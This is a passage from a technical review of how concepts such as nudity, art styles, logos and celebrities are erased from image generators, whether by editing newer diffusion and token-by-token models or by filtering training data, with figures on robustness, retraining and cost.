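$$\lVert F_\theta(x_T,c)-F_{\text{old}}(x_T,\varnothing)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert F_\theta(x_T,n)-F_{\text{old}}(x_T,n)\rVert^2$$

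$F$ is the whole generation process starting from noise $x_T$, $c$ is a prompt for the target, and $n$ is a neutral prompt. A prompt for the target should produce the picture that the original model would have made from the same noise with an empty prompt. Training works backwards through all the generation steps to learn which neurons to switch off.

The desired result is a picture, but the prompts that lead to it still name the concept to be erased. Zhang and colleagues used 20 such prompts. After erasure, a vision-language model detected copyrighted characters in 10 per cent of pictures and art styles in 1 per cent. Styles were easier to remove because the original model produced a recognisable one only 37 per cent of the time. Guns, knives and drugs still appeared in 43 per cent of pictures, compared with 78 per cent after ESD. The researchers attribute this difficulty to the objects'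 small size.

In this generator too, removing a concept worked better outside the attention layers. Switching off neurons in the attention layers left nudity in 34 per cent of pictures, compared with 4 per cent for the feed-forward and normalisation layers. The recovery tests again used only prompts.

### Do these methods work in newer generators?

Many removal methods don't transfer directly to newer designs. *EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes this, for FLUX, to the fact that the model has no separate cross-attention layers and uses the T5 text encoder. UCE's formula assumes that each phrase has the same vector at every layer, which isn't true in FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. These models use joint attention, in which text and image tokens share attention layers and keep changing each other.

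Words can still be used to find a concept in these models. *EraseAnything++* reports a linear relationship between FLUX's text vectors and its joint attention maps. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), swapping the values in FLUX's joint attention turned a cat into a dog or the reverse, while swapping the keys changed little. Guo and Du's negation method likewise depended on reversing the values and leaving the keys unchanged.

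Several 2026 methods use such links. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) removes celebrities, styles and nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 with a single steering vector and no retraining. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* also reports a test on Z-Image, a generator that processes text and image tokens in a single stream. In that test, the method changes only the layer that brings the text into the network, and the evidence is a set of example pictures. The layers that draw the picture stay unchanged, as they do in HiRM, the text-encoder edit by Lee and colleagues.

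The target formula in VisualErase does not depend on cross-attention or a particular text encoder. For a flow-matching model that mixes image and noise as $x_t=(1-t)\,x_{\text{src}}+t\,\epsilon$ and predicts the direction $\epsilon - x_{\text{src}}$, the equivalent target would be $(x_t-x_{\text{ref}})/t$. The method could therefore extend to FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 in principle, but Xiang and colleagues did not test this.

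Token-by-token generators need a different approach. ESD compares predictions with and without a prompt for the same partly formed image. *EAR* (2025) adapts this idea to Janus-Pro but, according to *Obliviate*, compares predictions from two different sequences of image tokens, one generated with the prompt and one without. The sequences soon diverge, so their predictions differ in much more than the target concept. When EAR removed nudity from Janus-Pro, FID rose from 12.4 to 31.6.

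*Obliviate* uses the same sequence for both predictions. Let $z$ be the scores that the model gives to each possible next token, before a softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$z_{\text{target}}=z_{\text{empty}}-\eta\,(z_{\text{concept}}-z_{\text{empty}})$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one of which continues a logo. With an empty prompt, both score 0, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. With the brand's name in the prompt, the logo token scores 2 and its probability is 88 per cent. At $\eta=2$, the setting for the generator Liquid, the logo token's target score is −4, which lowers its probability to about 2 per cent. Training applies such targets to every token in the sequence. When it removes nudity from Janus-Pro, it keeps FID at 12.3.

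These generators are very sensitive to exact wording. The table shows how often the Coca-Cola logo still appeared after training with either the phrase "Coca-Cola logo" or a long description of its lettering and colours.

| Generator | Before erasure | Trained with the name | Trained with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 94.6% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| Emu3-Gen | 98.7% | 4.1% | 91.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 87.8% | 0.2% | 19.6% |

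For nudity, by contrast, a fuller description reduced the average detection rate in Emu3-Gen to 4.8 per cent, from 27.8 per cent with a simple prompt. A single word may not evoke the many kinds of picture that nudity covers, whereas a brand has one precise name. Liquid and Janus-Pro are built on language models, so using a language model to process the prompt does not by itself stop erasure from depending on the choice of words.

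The method also becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. In Janus-Pro, erasing one or two kinds of object removed them completely, but erasing five left them in 47.6 per cent of pictures on average. Techniques from diffusion models transfer poorly to generators that build an image at progressively finer scales, so *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) offers another method for those. *Obliviate*'s recovery tests all use prompts, so they can't show whether its edited generators would still draw the target without a prompt.

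## Would leaving a concept out of the training data work better?

Leaving a concept out of the training data can remove it more thoroughly than editing the generator later, if the filter catches nearly all the pictures of it. But someone with the weights can add the concept back with a few examples, and training a new generator takes thousands of times as much computing as an edit. Researchers can also judge how well an edit erased a concept by comparing the edited generator with one trained without that concept.

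### Pictures, words or both

A developer can remove a concept's pictures from the training data, its name from the captions, or both. Removing the pictures makes the generator less likely to draw the concept whatever the prompt, while removing only the name weakens just the link from the word to the picture.

In the earlier example, a generator draws a church in one of every 1,000 unprompted pictures, and adding the word "church" multiplies the odds by 100,000. If no training caption had contained that word, typing it might leave the rate near one in 1,000, unless the text encoder gave "church" a vector close to that of "chapel". Churches would still turn up in pictures of villages and weddings. The unmentioned watermarks and QR codes that Liu and colleagues studied behaved in much this way.

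If the developer instead deletes the pictures of churches from the training data, no ordinary cue should produce a church, though the generator might assemble one from walls and towers. The word "church" can still affect the output, because it may remain in the captions of other pictures, such as a photograph of a street called Church Lane, and because a ready-made text encoder has learned its own associations from other data. If the developer removed those captions and associations too, the generator would not link the word to any particular picture.

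### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, is the best-known generator trained on filtered data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained it on attractive pictures from LAION-5B after using a classifier to remove adult content. The classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe, and a copy of the model card on Hugging Face gives a cut-off of 0.1, which is strict enough to exclude many harmless pictures.

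Two weeks later, Stability AI relaxed the cut-off to 0.98 for version 2.1. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the old filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. The new setting still removed adult content but had fewer false positives.

Stability AI built version 2.1 from version 2.0 instead of training it from scratch. It trained the smaller of the two 2.1 models for 220,000 more steps with the relaxed filter, after 1.4 million steps with the strict one. The Decoder reports that Emad Mostaque, who led the company, told critics that users could add explicit content back by fine-tuning.

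Artists' names also worked less well in version 2.0, although Stability AI had not singled out artists' pictures for removal. Fortune (2022) attributes the change to the way the new version encodes text. The effect resembles removing artists' names from the training data while keeping their pictures. Users could no longer ask for a style as easily, but the generator may still have been able to draw it.

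### A generator trained almost without art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, removed both pictures and words. They started with about 11 million photographs captioned by a vision-language model. One filter dropped pictures whose captions contained any word from a list of art words, 4.7 per cent of the collection. Another used CLIP to drop pictures that resembled art, 16.7 per cent of the collection.

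One of the researchers checked 10,000 pictures by hand before and after filtering. The share containing art fell from 3.15 to about 0.7 per cent. Most of the remaining art was sculptures, logos and installations, and none of it was a painting. Finding none in 10,000 is still compatible with up to about 2,700 paintings among the 9.11 million pictures that were left. The filters removed about a fifth of the collection, but only about 3 per cent of it contained art, so most of the discarded pictures must have been ordinary photographs.

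Ren and colleagues trained the image network and the compression network from scratch on photographs. They replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained only on text. BERT may encode the fact that Van Gogh was a painter, but its training never linked his name to a picture.

They then fitted a text vector to Van Gogh's paintings, the same kind of cue that often recovers objects after UCE or ESD-x. It brought out the style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in the new generator. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but it suggests that a text vector can't supply a style by itself, which supports the view that such vectors rely on knowledge that erasure left behind. The comparison isn't exact, because the new generator was trained on almost no paintings of any kind, whereas a model trained without Van Gogh could still use Monet's brushwork.

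Adding the style was easy once the weights could change. Ren and colleagues trained small adapters for 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings each. Let $c$ be a caption of a painting's content, and $c^*$ the same caption with "in the style of" and a made-up word added. The adapter minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c^*)-\epsilon\rVert^2+w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

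where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network without the adapter and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the network with it. The left-hand term teaches the style. The other keeps predictions unchanged when the made-up word is missing, so the network learns to depend on that word for the style. Setting $w$ to 50 instead of 0 raised the style score from 0.14 to 0.29 in a test that restyled existing pictures.

When generating new pictures, the adapters scored 0.34 for style, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. About 76 per cent of participants in a user study preferred the adapters' style. The adapters preserved content slightly less well (0.21 against 0.26). Prior exposure to art still helped StyleAligned, a method that copies a style without training. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 on the new generator.

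The art-free generator also provides roughly the comparison missing from Liu and Zhang's retraining tests. It learned each style from about 20 paintings on average, so a model's quickly relearning an erased style is weak evidence that the style had survived the erasure.

### What filters miss

A filter has to be very accurate to weaken a prompt that names the concept. Suppose the filter in the church example removes 95 per cent of church pictures, and the rest keep their captions. The unprompted rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. The word "church" still multiplies the odds by 100,000, so an ideal network would draw a church about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent before. A real network might learn less from so few pictures.

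Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children so that developers could leave them out of the training data. On a sample of pictures of people, the best method that used only captions found 59 per cent of those showing children, and the best that used only the picture found 88 per cent. Combining the two raised this to 94 per cent, but also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children.

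The low score for captions shows that filtering by text has the same weakness as erasing by name, because captions often omit what a picture shows. Because of the false alarms, generators trained on the filtered data also had more trouble with related things such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it publishes them. They also note that later studies still obtained explicit pictures from the Stable Diffusion 2 models, which were trained on filtered data.

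A broader filter can work better, but it can also make the generator less useful. According to Creţu and colleagues, OpenAI's GLIDE team trained a generator on data without people and then couldn't get it to draw any. Few users would want a general-purpose generator with that limitation. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) argues that filtering can also introduce new biases, and *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that it often fails to remove unwanted concepts adequately.

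### Building a whole from known parts

Even a perfect filter may fail if the excluded concept is a combination of things that remain in the data. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They trained small diffusion models on images of objects with two possible shapes, colours and sizes, and the models learned to draw combinations they had never seen. This ability appeared suddenly during training because every property has to be right at once. A model that gets each of the three properties right 50 per cent of the time gets all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, it gets all three right 86 per cent of the time.

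Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much variety this takes. They trained models on some pairings of shape and colour and tested them on the rest, keeping the number of training pictures at about 15,000. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, the models got about 40 per cent of the new pairings right. With four colours, they got between 59 and 100 per cent right, and with six or more, they always got all of them right. Adding more pictures of the same pairings gave no consistent benefit.

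So a developer who deleted every red triangle from the training data would probably not stop a generator from drawing one if it had seen triangles in many other colours. Models had more trouble with properties outside the range they were trained on. Those trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw one of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Those trained on images of two to seven circles drew other numbers of circles correctly only about half the time, with large differences between training runs.

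Models sometimes failed to recombine even familiar parts. When they had to combine shape with number, they drew the right shape in only 10 per cent of new cases, even after seeing three-quarters of the possible pairings. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) also found that some models succeeded and others failed when asked for more objects than the training pictures contained. The successful models based each part of the noise prediction on nearby pixels and only a few of the conditions. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed.

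All these models are small and learned from simple synthetic scenes, with numbers or labels instead of ordinary captions. But developers of large generators know about the risk. Child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult content, because a generator could combine the two. Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

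### Judging erasure against a model that never saw the concept

Two recent studies use a generator trained without the unwanted data as the standard for erasure. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, trained such generators with a style left out, then prompted them for that style. The generators drew a consistent but wrong style, with wavy backgrounds and a lot of brown and blue, and different training runs gave similar results. Models that had the style erased with ESD or EDiff instead produced neutral or inconsistent styles, although a classifier rated the erasure as 100 per cent successful for ESD and 98 per cent for EDiff.

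The name of a missing style can therefore still have a definite effect. This fits Lu and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a generator that has lost a concept should draw the nearest thing it can.

Cho and colleagues measure the difference between two generators by how probable each finds the other's pictures:

$$E_{x\sim p_{\text{never}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{never}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{erased}}(x\mid c)}\right]+E_{x\sim p_{\text{erased}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{erased}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{never}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

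The result is zero only if the two generators produce every picture with the same probability. For diffusion models, the researchers estimate it from errors in noise prediction. They report that many erasure methods leave a model further from the standard than it was before the edit. This shows that blocking a concept differs from never having learned it, though a user who only wants the style gone might not mind.

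George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, built an erasure method around the same standard. They can't compute what a retrained generator would draw, so they aim for the smallest change to the original that makes the concept rare:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid y)\propto p_{\text{old}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

Here $y$ is any prompt, and $E(x)$ is a penalty that is zero for pictures without the concept. Suppose that a prompt for a night sky produces Van Gogh's style 50 per cent of the time, Monet's 30 per cent and a photograph 20 per cent. If the penalty multiplies the weight of Van Gogh's style by 0.01, the shares become about 1, 59 and 40 per cent. Monet's style remains one and a half times as common as photographs. A generator retrained without Van Gogh's paintings might differ from this target, since the original may also have learned something about other pictures from them.

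The penalty depends on the finished picture, whatever the prompt, so the target also covers prompts that use synonyms or indirect descriptions. But TILDE still uses the concept's name to recognise it, by measuring the CLIP similarity between each picture and phrases such as "Van Gogh style".

The table shows averages for cartoon style, Van Gogh and Monet. The last column is Cho and colleagues' measure, where lower is better.

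| Method | Style removed | Related concepts kept | Distance from a model trained without the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 138 |
| ESD-x | 70% | 71% | 200 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 86% | 72% | 152 |
| MACE | 100% | 3% | 67,370 |
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 130 |

UCE comes almost as close to the standard as TILDE does, yet it removed the style in only 29 per cent of cases, so a small distance can mean that an edit changed very little. George and colleagues do not give a distance for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much each method improved on it. MACE nearly stopped working in this test, but *EMMA* found far milder damage, so MACE's figures here may reflect a problem with the settings.

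### Cost and later retraining

Erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about two hours on one A100 graphics card with *FADE* (2025), an erasure method with the same name as Cho and colleagues' measure. Ren and colleagues needed 11,432 A100 hours to train their small generator and put the figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 150,000.

Filtering also takes a lot of computing time. Creţu and colleagues estimate that one graphics card would need at least ten years to label a web collection of over two billion pictures. Developers can split the work across many cards and reuse the labels for later models. But a filter only covers concepts that someone thought to exclude before training, whereas developers can edit a trained model if an artist objects later.

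Leaving a concept out of the training data costs more, but it may also make the concept harder to restore by later retraining, though the direct comparisons come from language models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much new text was needed to restore medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion weights, models trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much as models edited with RMU, an unlearning method. Models trained with individual medical tokens removed, instead of whole documents, needed 13 times as much as the RMU models. Removing a captioned picture is more like removing a document than removing tokens, so the 1.5 figure may be the better guide for image generators.

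*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with gradient ascent on medical text, which suppresses medical knowledge while the model is still learning everything else. In language models with up to a billion weights, this more than doubled resistance to retraining compared with filtering alone or RMU. It did only limited damage to other abilities, unlike the gradient ascent that Lu and colleagues applied to image generators after training.
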